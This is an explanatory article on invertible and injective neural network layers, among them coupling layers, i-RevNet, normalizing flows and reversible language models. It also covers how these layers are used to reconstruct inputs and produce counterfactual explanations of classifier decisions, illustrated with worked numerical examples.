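# Invertible and injective neural network layers as a way to trace outputs back to inputs

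## What it means to run a network backwards

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a piece of text, into an output through a series of layers, each of which computes a new list of numbers from the previous one. Running a network backwards means starting from the output, or from the numbers at some layer in between, and working out which input led to them. This is possible in principle when the layers are injective, meaning they never give the same output for two different inputs. Many common layers are not injective over the full range of possible inputs, so researchers have either designed special injective layers or settled for approximate reconstructions. Researchers study inversion partly to explain and audit what a model does, and partly out of concern for privacy, since anyone who can invert a layer can recover a user's data from its numbers.

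### Layers, activations and preimages

A network with layers f₁ to f_L computes f_L(… f₂(f₁(x)) …) for an input x. A layer's activation is the list of numbers it outputs for a given input. In an image classifier, the last activation holds one score, called a logit, for each class, such as "school bus" or "apple". A fixed formula, the softmax, converts the logits into probabilities. At each layer, a transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, has a separate list of numbers, called a hidden state, for every token (a word or piece of a word) in its text. The model predicts the next token from the last-token state, the hidden state at the final position of the prompt.

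To undo the chain, one undoes the last layer first and works back to the input. Some functions cannot be undone from the output alone. Squaring, for example, maps both 3 and −3 to 9, so the 9 alone doesn't determine which was the input. The preimage of a point in the output space is the set of all inputs that map to it. Under squaring, the preimage of 9 is {−3, 3}, and the preimage of −4 is empty. On the positive numbers alone, squaring is injective, and 9 comes only from 3. As a map from the positive numbers to the positive numbers, it is also bijective, which means that it is injective and reaches every point of the output space, so each point there comes from exactly one input.

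A function can be injective without being bijective. The function that sends x to the pair (x, 2x) gives every number a different pair, but no number gives the pair (1, 5). *Globally Injective ReLU Networks* (Puthawala, Kothari and colleagues, 2020) describes such a function as invertible on its range, which means that the inverse exists only for outputs the function can produce.

The most common source of lost information in ordinary networks is the ReLU, or rectified linear unit, which keeps positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative numbers with 0. The preimage of 2 is {2}, but the preimage of 0 contains 0 and every negative number. A ReLU layer applies this rule to each entry of a list, so (2, −1) and (2, −7) both become (2, 0). Puthawala and colleagues point out that the same layer is injective on lists of positive numbers. They also give an example of an injective network in which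 one layer is not injective. In this network, a second ReLU directly follows an injective ReLU layer and changes nothing, because it never receives a negative number.

So the set of allowed inputs matters as much as the layer. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) notes that transformers are not invertible on arbitrary lists of numbers but may be on the inputs they actually receive, which are sequences of tokens from a finite vocabulary. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that, under mild assumptions, different prompts almost surely give different last-token states.

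### Three questions about an output

Someone who wants to trace an output back may be asking any of these questions:

- Which input produced this activation?
- Which other inputs would have produced it too?
- Which parts of the input did the decision depend on?

Inversion answers the first two questions directly because both are about the preimage. If the layers up to that point are injective, the preimage contains only the actual input. If they are not, it contains several inputs, and identifying the actual one requires outside knowledge. The full set still shows which differences between inputs have disappeared by that layer.

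Reconstructing a network's input exactly does not show which parts of the input affected the output. Suppose the first layer maps the input (a, b) to the activation (a + b, b), and the last layer subtracts the second number from the first to get a score. The input (3, 2) gives the activation (5, 2) and the score 3. One can recover both a and b exactly from the activation, but the score always equals a, so b has no effect on it. For example, changing b from 2 to 7 changes the activation to (10, 7) but leaves the score at 3.

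Several papers distinguish the information a network holds from how the network produces its output. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, contrasted methods that look at how a network arrives at an output with their own, which looked for the information the output preserves. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, separate information that an activation holds from information that later layers use, and cite experiments in which language models encoded linguistic properties that their task did not require. The usual way to test whether a network uses a piece of information is to change or remove it and see whether the output changes. *How Do Deep Networks Encode and Selectively Use Information?* (2026) uses inversion to find hypotheses and bases every causal conclusion on separate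 measurements and interventions.

An exact inverse can still help show what an output depends on, if someone adds assumptions. In *Decision Explanation and Feature Importance for Invertible Networks*, Zhuang, Dvornek and colleagues (2019) took the two most probable classes for an image and found the nearest activation at which both classes score the same. They then inverted that activation and treated the difference between the resulting image and the original as the explanation. The inversion is exact, but the researchers chose which two classes to compare and chose to measure "nearest" by straight-line distance between activations. Different choices would have given a different explanation.

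### Why class scores cannot identify an image

A standard image classifier for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, takes pictures of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each, or 150,528 numbers, and outputs 1,000 scores, called logits. Some pictures must share the same scores, because a picture takes up about 1.2 million bits at 8 bits per colour value, while 1,000 scores at 32 bits each take up 32,000. This would also be true if pixel values could vary continuously, since no continuous function from such a space into one of lower dimension is injective. The softmax, which turns the logits into probabilities, loses a little more information. Adding the same constant to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so logits of (2, 1) and (5, 4) give identical predictions.

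Most classifiers lose information gradually from layer to layer, but a network can classify well without discarding information early. In *i-RevNet*, Jacobsen, Smeulders and Oyallon (2018) built a classifier in which every layer keeps all 150,528 numbers until the end, where they form 3,072 channels on a grid of 7 by 7 positions. The network then averages each channel over its 49 positions and computes 1,000 scores from the 3,072 averages. Its top-1 error on ImageNet was 26.7%, against 24.7% for a conventional network with a similar number of parameters. A larger version, injective but not bijective, matched the conventional network's 24.7% with about seven times as many parameters.

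One can avoid losing information at the end by starting the inversion from an inner layer, before the averaging, or by storing what the final step would discard next to the scores. For example, the sum a + b = 5 could have come from (3, 2) or (4, 1), but if b = 2 is stored with it, only (3, 2) is possible.

### Approximate inversion by search and by trained decoders

Ordinary image classifiers have no exact inverse, and for them researchers turned to approximation. The idea of searching for an input that matches a given output goes back at least to a 1986 paper by R. J. Williams. Mahendran and Vedaldi brought it to modern image networks. Their method starts from random noise and changes the pixels step by step to make the following quantity small:

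‖Φ(x) − a‖² + λR(x)

Here a is the activation to invert, Φ(x) is the activation of the candidate image x, and R(x) is a penalty on images that look unnatural, with extreme pixel values or abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels. λ sets the weight of the penalty. The experiments covered 100 ImageNet photographs and every stage of a close copy of AlexNet, a well-known 2012 classifier. The remaining mismatch between Φ(x) and a rarely exceeded 20% of the average distance between the activations of two different photographs, and it was 8.5% for the final scores.

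That error compares activations, so it can be small even when the picture is wrong. From a single set of final scores, they produced five visibly different images with nearly identical scores. Inverting a photograph of a flamingo gave an image with several copies of the bird, in different places and at different sizes. When they weakened the penalty, the activations still matched very closely, but the result barely resembled a photograph. All of these images fit the activation, and the penalty determines which of them the search returns.

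In *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015) trained a second network, a decoder, to predict the image from the activation. The decoder took about 5 milliseconds per image, compared with 6 seconds for the search. Because it was trained to minimise the squared error in the pixels, its best possible output is the average of all natural images that give the activation, weighted by how common they are. If two equally common photographs share an activation, and a pixel is black in one and white in the other, the decoder makes that pixel grey. The resulting image may not give the original activation. Blur in a reconstruction is therefore a rough sign of what the layers have discarded.

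A decoder also fills gaps using what it learned from its training data. Dosovitskiy and Brox gave their decoder features computed from greyscale pictures and had it produce colour pictures. It often coloured sky, sea and grass correctly, although the features contained no colour information. It left some people grey and got other things wrong.

The two methods gave different results on nearly the same copy of AlexNet. Images found by search from the top layers were sharper but lost the colours and positions of the original, whereas the decoder recovered colour and rough position even from the final scores. The colour cannot have come only from what the decoder learned in training, because Dosovitskiy and Brox changed a red apple in a photograph to green or blue and could still reconstruct its colour from the scores. So the search had missed information that was present, while in the greyscale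 test the decoder supplied information that was absent. Someone looking only at a reconstructed picture cannot tell these cases apart.

Later work improved the pictures without removing this ambiguity. In *Adversarial Neural Network Inversion via Auxiliary Knowledge Alignment*, Yang, Chang and Liang (2019) carried out a privacy attack on a face-recognition classifier by training a decoder on other faces, of the kind an attacker could collect from the internet. The decoder could reconstruct faces from only the largest fifth of the scores because it had learned what faces generally look like, which made up for the information the scores lacked. *FeatInv* (Neukirch and Vielhaben, 2025) used a diffusion model, the type of system that generates realistic images, as the decoder. A realistic result makes it even harder to tell which details come from the activation.

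A faithful picture also doesn't prove where an activation came from. In *Readout Representation*, Onoo, Nagano and Kamitani (2025) added heavy noise to activations before inverting them by search. In the lower and middle layers of VGG19, another image classifier, they still recovered the original picture almost unchanged, even though that picture doesn't produce the noisy activation. Shu (2026) notes in *From Preimage Search To Source-Grounded Feature Inversion* that the starting point and penalty in a search select one of many matching inputs, and that a decoder's answer also depends on its architecture and training data.

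Exact inverses were meant to remove this dependence on assumptions. The i-RevNet consists of coupling layers, which compute an amount from one half of the numbers and add it to the other half, so that the inverse can subtract it. This calculation uses no assumptions about natural images. Jacobsen and colleagues recovered ImageNet photographs from the last layer before the averaging with a relative error of 3 × 10⁻⁶. The error was 5 × 10⁻⁶ on random noise, where knowledge of photographs would not help.

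### How much an inverse magnifies errors

A layer can be inverted in theory if no two inputs share an output. Because computers round numbers, it also matters in practice how far apart the outputs are. For example, a layer that sends (x, y) to (2x, 0.01y) turns a circle of radius 1 into an ellipse that extends 2 units from its centre in one direction and 0.01 in the other. Here 2 and 0.01 are the layer's singular values, the factors by which a linear map stretches or shrinks space along its principal directions. The inverse divides by these factors, so it halves any error in the first coordinate and multiplies any error in the second by 100. An activation that is off by 0.001 in the second coordinate therefore leads back to an input that is off by 0.1.

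The inverse Lipschitz constant expresses the worst case as a single number. It is the largest c for which

‖F(x₁) − F(x₂)‖ ≥ c ‖x₁ − x₂‖

holds for every pair of inputs. In the example c is the smaller singular value, 0.01. If an activation carries an error of size δ, the exact inverse returns an input that is off by at most δ/c. Behrmann, Vicol and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating Exploding Inverses in Invertible Neural Networks*, use this bound with the Lipschitz constant of the inverse, which equals 1/c, and add a further term for the rounding that happens during the inversion itself.

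A linear layer with c = 0 maps some direction to zero and so is not injective, but a nonlinear function can be injective even when c = 0. Squaring is injective on the positive numbers, for example. The distance between x₁² and x₂² is x₁ + x₂ times the distance between x₁ and x₂, and that factor can be arbitrarily small near zero, so c = 0. Restricted to numbers from 1 upwards, squaring has c = 2 and a stable inverse.

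Near any given input, a nonlinear network can be approximated by a linear map, whose singular values depend on that input. Jacobsen and colleagues computed these values for the i-RevNet at a typical photograph. The largest 1,000 of the 150,528 singular values accounted for 80% of the sum of their squares, and the largest 10,000 for 97%. Along the remaining 140,000 or so directions, the network's response is about 60 times weaker, on a root-mean-square average, than along the top 1,000. Rounding errors were too small to spoil the reconstructions, but a larger change to the activation along a weak direction would alter the recovered image far more than the same change along a strong one.

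## Layers that are built to have an exact inverse

In an invertible neural network (INN), every layer has an exact inverse that a computer can evaluate. Most INNs, including the i-RevNet, use a few layer types. Each type either requires extra computation or limits how the layer can transform its input.

### Additive coupling layers

An additive coupling layer splits its input into two halves, x₁ and x₂, and computes

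y₁ = x₂ + F(x₁)
y₂ = x₁

F can be any function whose output has the same size as x₂, and is usually a small neural network. The inverse is

x₁ = y₂
x₂ = y₁ − F(y₂)

Suppose F(x) = ReLU(3x − 4) and the input is x₁ = 2, x₂ = 5. Then F(x₁) = 2, and the layer outputs (x₂ + F(x₁), x₁) = (7, 2). To recover the input, we read off x₁ = 2, compute F(2) = 2 again, and subtract it from 7 to get x₂ = 5. This works even though F has no inverse (it gives 0 for every x up to 4/3), because the output includes x₁, so we only need to run F forwards.

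Dinh, Krueger and Bengio proposed this layer in *NICE* (2014) for modelling probability distributions. Jacobsen and colleagues point out that it resembles the Feistel cipher, an encryption scheme that also scrambles one half of the data using the other. The inverse takes no more computation than the layer itself.

The main restriction is that each layer leaves half of the numbers unchanged, so the next layer has to change them. Two numbers in the same half also can't influence each other within a single layer. Dinh and colleagues found that at least three layers are needed for every number to be able to influence every other, and they generally used four. Each layer also preserves volume, so if it stretches space in some directions, it must shrink it in others. Dinh and colleagues therefore end their network with a step that multiplies each number by its own learned factor.

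Image classifiers first used additive coupling to save memory. Training a network normally requires storing every layer's activations, because the weight updates are calculated from them. *The Reversible Residual Network* (Gomez, Ren and colleagues, 2017) introduced RevNet, a classifier that instead recomputes each layer's activations from those of the next layer. This takes 33% to 50% more computation. On ImageNet, RevNet misclassified 23.10% of images, against 23.01% for a conventional residual network (ResNet) with almost the same number of parameters. RevNet was not invertible from end to end, because it kept a handful of ordinary layers that shrink the image and lose information. It stored the activations at those layers.

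### Affine coupling layers

An affine coupling layer multiplies as well as adds. Dinh, Sohl-Dickstein and Bengio (2016), in *Density estimation using Real NVP*, introduced the following version, written here in the same order as above:

y₁ = x₂ · exp(s(x₁)) + t(x₁)
y₂ = x₁

The functions s and t can again be any networks. The exponential is never zero, so we can always divide by it, and the inverse is x₂ = (y₁ − t(y₂)) · exp(−s(y₂)). For example, if x₁ = 2 gives a scale factor of 3 and a shift of 2, then x₂ = 5 becomes 3 · 5 + 2 = 17, and the inverse gives (17 − 2)/3 = 5.

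Computing the layer and computing its inverse take the same amount of work, and the layer no longer has to preserve volume. But a scale factor can come very close to zero, and the inverse then magnifies errors. In their work on exploding inverses, Behrmann and colleagues proved that additive layers have a fixed limit on this magnification, as long as there is a limit to how much F stretches distances, while affine layers have no such limit.

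### Invertible downsampling and 1×1 convolutions

Image classifiers usually shrink the grid of pixel positions as they get deeper, which lets later layers combine information from distant parts of the image. Conventional networks shrink the grid by skipping positions or by keeping only the largest value in each small square, which discards numbers. Invertible downsampling keeps all the numbers by cutting each channel into squares of 2 by 2 positions and moving the four values of each square into four separate channels. An image of 224 by 224 positions and 3 channels becomes a grid of 112 by 112 positions and 12 channels, and still has 150,528 numbers. Moving the values back to their original positions inverts the step.

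The rearrangement needs no arithmetic, but the number of channels quadruples each time the grid halves in height and width, so the layers that follow are larger. Jacobsen and colleagues reported that these larger layers made the i-RevNet take a third longer to train than a plain RevNet.

A network of coupling layers also needs a way to exchange channels between the two halves. Real NVP reversed the order of the channels between layers. *Glow* (Kingma and Dhariwal, 2018) replaced this with a learned 1×1 convolution, which multiplies the list of channel values at each position by the same square matrix W. The inverse multiplies by W⁻¹. For example, if W has the rows (2, 1) and (1, 1), it turns channel values of (3, 4) into (10, 7). The inverse matrix, with the rows (1, −1) and (−1, 2), turns them back into (3, 4).

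In Kingma and Dhariwal's experiments, the model fitted its data better with the learned matrix W than with a fixed reordering, and computing time rose by only about 7%. W must be square, so the layer can't add or remove channels, and W must not map any nonzero vector to zero. The layer mixes the channels at each position but doesn't mix neighbouring pixels. Truong, Duong and colleagues considered this too inflexible, and in *Generative Flow via Invertible n × n Convolution* (2019) they designed an invertible convolution that covers larger squares.

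### Invertible residual layers

An ordinary residual layer computes y = x + g(x), where g is a small network, and does not split its input. Such a layer is not always invertible. If g(x) = −x, for example, every input gives 0. Behrmann, Grathwohl and colleagues proved in *Invertible Residual Networks* (2018) that the layer is invertible whenever g has a Lipschitz constant L below 1, which means that g's outputs for any two inputs are at most L times as far apart as the inputs.

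If two inputs are a distance d apart, the function g can bring them closer by at most L · d, so their outputs are at least (1 − L) · d apart and can't coincide. The inverse therefore magnifies errors by at most 1/(1 − L).

There is no formula for the inverse, but one can find it by repeated substitution. One starts with the guess x⁰ = y and repeats

xᵏ⁺¹ = y − g(xᵏ)

Let g(x) = 0.5x and x = 2, so that y = x + g(x) = 3. Start with 3 as the first guess, and compute each new guess as 3 − g(previous guess). The next guesses are 1.5, 2.25, 1.875, 2.0625 and so on. The error halves at each step and is about 0.001 after ten steps. The guesses converge faster when g has a smaller Lipschitz constant L.

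To keep L below 1, Behrmann and colleagues rescaled every weight matrix inside g during training so that it stretches no direction by more than a chosen factor c. They tested this on two collections of small photographs, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which have 10 and 100 classes. Without the constraint, the network misclassified 6.69% of the CIFAR-10 images and 23.97% of the CIFAR-100 images. The error rates were 6.78% and 24.58% with c = 0.9, and 8.71% and 29.45% with c = 0.5. The constraint increased the time per training step from 0.2 to 0.5 seconds. Inversion needed 5 to 20 repetitions before the errors in the picture became invisible.

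They also tried the same inversion on networks without the constraint. It failed on those trained on CIFAR images but worked on one trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. So a network can be invertible without being designed that way, although they found this hard to predict.

Glow had an error above 12% on CIFAR-10 when used as a classifier, while a residual network of similar size reached 8.03%. Coupling layers alone can't explain this gap, because an i-RevNet, also made of coupling layers, reached 5.6% in the same tests. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (2020) extends the method of repeated substitution to self-attention, the operation by which transformers combine information from different tokens.

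### Normalizing flows and the change of variables

A normalizing flow is an INN that turns data into a simple probability distribution, usually a Gaussian (bell curve) in each dimension. Because the network is invertible, it also gives every input x a probability density, through the change-of-variables formula:

p_X(x) = p_Z(f(x)) · |det J(x)|

Here f is the network, p_Z is the simple density, and J(x) is the Jacobian, the matrix of the linear map that approximates f near x. Near x, f scales small volumes by the absolute value of the determinant of J(x).

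For example, in one dimension, the network f(x) = 2x stretches the interval from 0 to 0.1 onto the interval from 0 to 0.2. Both intervals contain the same probability, so the density is twice as high on the shorter one. The determinant in the formula supplies this factor of 2.

To train a flow, one adjusts the weights so that the training examples receive high density. Without the determinant, the network could do this by squeezing all the data together at the peak of the Gaussian. The determinant removes this advantage because squeezing reduces the volume factor. To generate a new example, one draws a random point from the Gaussian and runs the network backwards.

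For a general layer with d inputs, the computation needed for a determinant grows with d³, which is prohibitive for images. Coupling layers avoid this because their Jacobian is triangular, so its determinant is the product of its diagonal entries. This is the product of the scale factors for an affine layer and 1 for an additive layer. A 1×1 convolution requires computing only the determinant of the small matrix W. Invertible residual layers lack a similarly simple formula, so Behrmann and colleagues approximated the logarithm of the determinant with the first few terms of an infinite series. With five terms, the computation took about four times as long as for a classifier.

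Flows are often compared by the average number of bits they would need to encode one colour value, where fewer is better. On CIFAR-10, Real NVP scored 3.49, the residual version 3.45 and Glow 3.35.

More recent flows use autoregressive layers, which scale and shift each number by amounts computed from all the numbers before it. *Masked Autoregressive Flow for Density Estimation* (2017) shows that a coupling layer is a special case of an autoregressive layer. The general version is more flexible, but slower to invert. It computes the density of an example in one pass, while the inverse takes D passes because it recovers the example's D numbers one at a time.

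According to *Image Generation Models* (2026), interest in flows declined around 2021 and 2022, when other kinds of image generators succeeded, and revived in 2025 with TarFlow, an Apple model that computes the scales and shifts with a transformer. *STARFlow* (2025) scaled this design up to high-resolution images, and *Normalizing Trajectory Models* (2026) builds on it. *Bridging Stochastic Flow Maps and Boltzmann Generators with Normalizing Flows* (2026) applies Apple's TarFlow and STARFlow designs to molecules because its method needs exact densities. The paper uses STARFlow's replacement for the exponential scale factor because exp(α) becomes too large for the computer's number format once α reaches about 88.

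### Does a classifier need to lose information?

Jacobsen and colleagues built the i-RevNet to test the common belief that classifiers work by gradually discarding whatever is irrelevant to the class. They replaced the RevNet's remaining lossy layers with invertible downsampling. Each coupling function F consists of three convolutions, each preceded by a ReLU and a normalization step. The coupling layers preserve all the information in their input even though the functions inside them lose some.

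The bijective version has 300 layers and downsamples the image five times, to a final grid of 7 by 7 positions. The injective version has only 56 layers but is much wider. It first rearranges the image into 48 channels and adds another 48 filled with zeros, so every later layer has twice as many numbers as the image. The table compares both versions with conventional networks. Top-1 error is the share of ImageNet pictures for which the network's highest-scoring class is wrong.

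| Network | Top-1 error | Parameters | Inverse up to the final averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 24.7% | 26 million | none |
| RevNet | 25.2% | 28 million | none |
| i-RevNet, injective | 24.7% | 181 million | for activations that an image can produce |
| i-RevNet, bijective | 26.7% | 29 million | for every activation |

Jacobsen and colleagues attributed the bijective version's higher error to its early layers having few channels, and thought further tuning would narrow the gap.

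Both versions still lose information in the final averaging, the ReLU that follows it and the projection onto the 1,000 classes, so the experiment shows only that a network can preserve all information about its input until these last steps.

To find out how the earlier layers contribute to classification, Jacobsen and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the averaged activations at different depths, using 100 of the ImageNet classes. The classifiers' accuracy rose steadily with depth, much as it did for a ResNet. At the last layer, accuracy fell noticeably only when they kept fewer than about 200 of the directions in which the activations vary most. The activation still contains details that don't matter for the class, but a small part of it is enough to tell the classes apart.

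Liu, Qin and colleagues (2020), in *Are Deep Neural Architectures Losing Information?*, argued that a network preserves all the information in its input if and only if it is invertible, and called invertibility "indispensable". Their experiments were on image restoration, where fine detail matters more than in classification. A network built from Glow layers removed noise better than the conventional networks they compared it with, and had fewer parameters. They answered the objection that an invertible network must also preserve noise by arguing that it can shrink the noise to values too close to zero to see.

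An inverse can also produce images from activations that no existing photograph produced. Jacobsen and colleagues took points along the straight line between the activations of two pictures and inverted them. The images were noisy but mostly recognizable, and in some sequences of faces the head appeared to rotate. They suggested that one could "back-track a property from the feature space to the input space", that is, find a property in the activations and then see what it corresponds to in the picture.

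### Equal dimensions and ways around them

The layers described so far output as many numbers as they receive. A layer with fewer outputs than inputs can't be injective, for the same reason that class scores can't identify an image. A bijective network therefore can't summarize an image in a shorter list of numbers. *Estimating Dataset Dimension via Singular Metrics under the Manifold Hypothesis* (2025) notes the same limit for invertible autoencoders, which always use their full output space even when the data would fit into a smaller one.

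Real NVP reduces computation while keeping the output's dimension the same as the input's. At regular intervals it sets aside half of the numbers and processes only the rest, then recombines them all at the end.

Padding the input with zeros allows layers to be wider than the input, as in the injective i-RevNet. Behrmann and colleagues did the same in their residual classifiers, which extend the three colour channels to 16. Padding makes the network injective but no longer bijective, so an edited activation may not correspond to any input. Suppose the input 3 is padded to (3, 0), and the next layer adds the first number to the second, giving (3, 3). If someone changes this activation to (3, 4), the inverse of that layer returns (3, 1), which is not a padded input because its second number is not 0. Dropping the 1 leaves the input 3, but that input produces (3, 3), not (3, 4).

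An invertible neural network (INN) can also be used to map a short code injectively into the larger space of images. *PIE* (Beitler, Sosnovik and Smeulders, 2021) trains an INN whose output has two parts, a code z to keep and a remainder r to discard. Training pushes r towards a value g(z) that depends only on the code. To reconstruct the image, one replaces r with g(z) and inverts the network. Different codes always give different images, but the reconstruction is exact only for images whose remainder equals g(z).

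Beitler and colleagues compressed handwritten digits from 784 numbers to 10 in this way. When they allowed r to vary around g(z) with a variance of 0.01 or 0.1, the reconstructions resembled the originals. With a variance of 1, the network could no longer reconstruct the digits.

### How widely researchers use these designs

Invertible layers remain a specialist choice, and in language models their main purpose is to save memory. Gal, Eliasof and colleagues (2025), in *Reversing Large Language Models for Efficient Training and Fine-Tuning*, describe their use in language modelling as limited so far. In its simplest form, their transformer computes the hidden states p of the next layer as

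pₗ₊₁ = pₗ₋₁ + 2h · f(pₗ)

where f is an ordinary transformer block and h is a fixed step size. This is an additive coupling layer in which the hidden states of two successive layers play the part of the two halves. To invert it, one needs the hidden states of both layers, at every token position. The last layer's hidden states are not enough by themselves.

Gal and colleagues trained two models the size of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, with this kind of update. The smaller model predicted held-out text slightly worse than a standard transformer (a loss of 2.915 against 2.902), and the larger one slightly better (2.618 against 2.699). Training could fit about ten times as many texts in the same memory at once, but required 30% to 50% more computation.

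They also converted existing models by approximating the original layers with reversible ones and training the result to reproduce the original's output probabilities. One such model, SmolLM2, scored 49.0% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 50.4% before conversion. The converted model is a close imitation, so an auditor can't use its inverse to recover what happened inside the original.

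Two later projects applied reversible layers to mixture-of-experts models, in which each token passes through only a few of many subnetworks. *RevFFN* (2025) wraps reversible blocks around the layers of an existing model, Qwen2-MoE, to reduce the resources needed for further training. In *Reversible Foundations*, Shravan (2026) trained a model with about 119 billion parameters on a single machine with eight graphics processors. The project is good evidence that reversible layers work at that size, but it doesn't show whether they affect the model's quality, because an ordinary version would not have fitted into memory for comparison.

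A few recent projects with image networks use the inverse itself. *An inpainting approach to manipulate asymmetry in pre-operative breast images* (2025) adapts Glow and i-RevNet so that a single network can remove regions from a medical image and fill them in. *Galaxy Morphology Classification with Counterfactual Explanation* (2025) adds an invertible flow to a galaxy image classifier and uses it to produce counterfactuals, which are versions of an image changed so that the classifier would label them differently.

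## Carrying a classifier's decision back to the input

An invertible classifier can show how an input would have to change for the decision to change. Researchers edit the features inside the network, where the decision is a simple calculation, and then run the network backwards to get the changed input, called a counterfactual.

Counterfactuals can reveal what a map of important pixels can't. *Diffeomorphic Counterfactuals With Generative Models* (Dombrowski, Gerken and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a data set in which every circle is twice as large as every square. A classifier could learn to go by size and ignore shape. A counterfactual would expose this by turning a small square into a large square.

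### Projecting features onto a decision boundary

Zhuang and colleagues treated an invertible classifier as two stages. An invertible map T turns the input x into a feature vector t = T(x) with as many numbers as x. A linear classifier then gives each class k the score

y_k = w_k · t + b_k

where w_k is a list of weights and b_k is a constant. In their image networks, T consists mainly of additive coupling layers and invertible downsampling. The final averaging over positions is linear, so they merged it with the weights and never had to invert it.

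Two classes i and j are equally probable when their scores are equal. With w = w_i − w_j and b = b_i − b_j, the boundary between them is the set of feature vectors for which

s(t) = w · t + b = 0

This is a flat plane in feature space, although the matching boundary in input space can be curved. The shortest path from t to the plane runs along w. Moving from t to t − αw lowers s by α‖w‖², so s reaches zero when α = s(t)/‖w‖². The nearest boundary point is therefore

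t_p = t − (s(t)/‖w‖²) w

Inverting T maps the boundary point t_p back to an input, x_p = T⁻¹(t_p). Zhuang and colleagues defined the explanation of the decision on input x as x − x_p.

The calculation needs no search, but it considers only two classes at a time. If the classifier has more than two, a third class may score higher than both at t_p. Choosing the two most probable classes for the original image, as Zhuang and colleagues did, makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

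### An explanation that changes an irrelevant input

Consider a classifier with two inputs and the map

T(x₁, x₂) = (x₁, x₂ + x₁²)

Its inverse is T⁻¹(t₁, t₂) = (t₁, t₂ − t₁²). Let the score be s = 2t₁ − 2, where a positive score means class A and a negative score means class B. Since t₁ equals x₁, the decision depends only on whether x₁ is above or below 1.

For the input (3, −8), the steps are:

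- T maps the input to the features (3, 1), and the score is 2 · 3 − 2 = 4.
- The weights are w = (2, 0), so ‖w‖² = 4 and α = 4/4 = 1.
- The projection is (3, 1) − (2, 0) = (1, 1).
- The inverse maps (1, 1) back to (1, 1 − 1²) = (1, 0).

The explanation is (3, −8) − (1, 0) = (2, −8). It changes x₂ by 8 and x₁ by 2, although x₁ alone determines the class. The nearest boundary point in input space is (1, −8), which is 2 away, while (1, 0) is about 8.2 away. Using (1, −8) would give the explanation (2, 0).

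The discrepancy arises because the projection measures distance in feature space. It keeps t₂ = x₂ + x₁² fixed, so when x₁² falls from 9 to 1, x₂ must rise by 8. A second classifier with T(x) = x and the same score 2t₁ − 2 would make the same decision on every input, but its explanation would be (2, 0).

The more useful boundary point depends on the question. Suppose the training data lie along the curve x₂ = 1 − x₁². The points (3, −8) and (1, 0) are on this curve, but (1, −8) is far from it. The point (1, 0) is better for seeing a realistic borderline case, while (1, −8) is better for learning which inputs the classifier uses.

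The pulled-back point is realistic here only because T turns the curve into the straight line t₂ = 1. Training a normalizing flow encourages this arrangement of the features, while ordinary classifier training doesn't, which is one reason later methods use flows.

### Weighting the difference by the gradient

Zhuang and colleagues also defined an importance score for each input number i. It multiplies the change in that number by the slope of the score at the boundary point:

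importance_i = |∂s/∂x_i(x_p) · (x_i − x_p,i)|

In the example, s = 2x₁ − 2 has the gradient (2, 0) everywhere, so the importance of x₁ is |2 · 2| = 4 and the importance of x₂ is |0 · (−8)| = 0. Multiplying by the gradient removes the change in x₂, which does not affect the score. The remaining 4 is exactly the difference in score between the input and the boundary.

The result is exact because this score is a linear function of the inputs. For other networks, the formula relies on a linear approximation around x_p, which can miss an input that affects the score. Suppose the score in the example were t₁ + t₂, which equals x₁ + x₂ + x₁². The input (0.5, 1.25) then scores 2, and its pulled-back boundary point is (−0.5, 0.25). The gradient at that point is (0, 1), so the formula gives x₁ zero importance, even though lowering x₁ alone from 0.5 to −0.5 would reduce the score from 2 to 1.

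### Tests on moons, ten features and digits

Zhuang and colleagues first drew the boundary for two-dimensional points arranged in two interleaving half circles, known as moons. They used the inverse to map the straight boundary in feature space back to the input space, where it is a curve. The curve followed the moons poorly after training on 1% of the data, but it followed their shape after training on all of the data, when the classes were also further apart in feature space. The inverse can therefore show a whole boundary, at least when the input has few enough dimensions to plot.

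They tested the importance score on artificial data with two classes and ten features, only three of which carried information about the class. The score identified the correct three and gave results similar to those of a random forest, a standard method that combines many decision trees. This is the best evidence in the paper that the method finds what a classifier relies on, because they knew in advance which features mattered. But the test covered only the gradient-weighted score, not the plain difference x − x_p.

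The third test used handwritten digits from MNIST and a classifier with over 99% accuracy. Zhuang and colleagues gradually moved an image's features towards the decision boundary with another digit and inverted them along the way. When an 8 moved towards the boundary with 3, its left half faded. When a 7 moved towards the boundary with 2, a line appeared at the bottom. These changes match how people tell the digits apart, but the researchers judged them by eye and did not check whether the visible changes alone would alter the classifier's decision.

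### Counterfactuals from the classifier's own inverse

A point on the decision boundary often corresponds to an ambiguous image, such as one between a cat and a dog. Moving past the boundary gives an image that the network confidently assigns to the other class. *ECINN* (Hvilshøj, Iosifidis and Assent, 2021) produces both kinds of image with an invertible neural network that serves as generator and classifier.

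Their network f is a normalizing flow that fits a separate Gaussian to the features of each class. The Gaussians are spherical with equal variance, and the one for class k is centred at μ_k. If the classes are equally common, the network assigns an image to the class under which its density is highest. The change-of-variables formula multiplies every class's density by the same determinant, so the determinant doesn't affect the comparison, and the network picks the class whose centre is nearest to the image's features. The boundary between two classes is the plane midway between their centres, so this is again a linear classifier on invertible features.

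To change an image from class p to class q, ECINN adds a multiple of one fixed vector to its features:

x̂ = f⁻¹(f(x) + αΔ)

Here Δ is the average feature vector of the training images that the network assigns to q, minus the average for p. Hvilshøj and colleagues reasoned that details unrelated to the class, such as the background, would cancel out in these averages.

The value α = α₀ puts the features exactly on the boundary. If the averages coincide with the centres μ_p and μ_q, this gives the same point as the projection by Zhuang and colleagues. For a confident counterfactual, Hvilshøj and colleagues used the rule of thumb α₁ = 4/5 + α₀/2. An image at the centre of class p has α₀ = 1/2 and α₁ = 1.05, which moves its features slightly past the centre of q. α₁ exceeds α₀ only when α₀ is below 1.6, so the rule can fail, but they found that it reached the target class in practice.

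Each counterfactual takes one forward pass and one inverse pass, whereas a search method cited by Hvilshøj and colleagues can evaluate the classifier up to a thousand times under its default settings.

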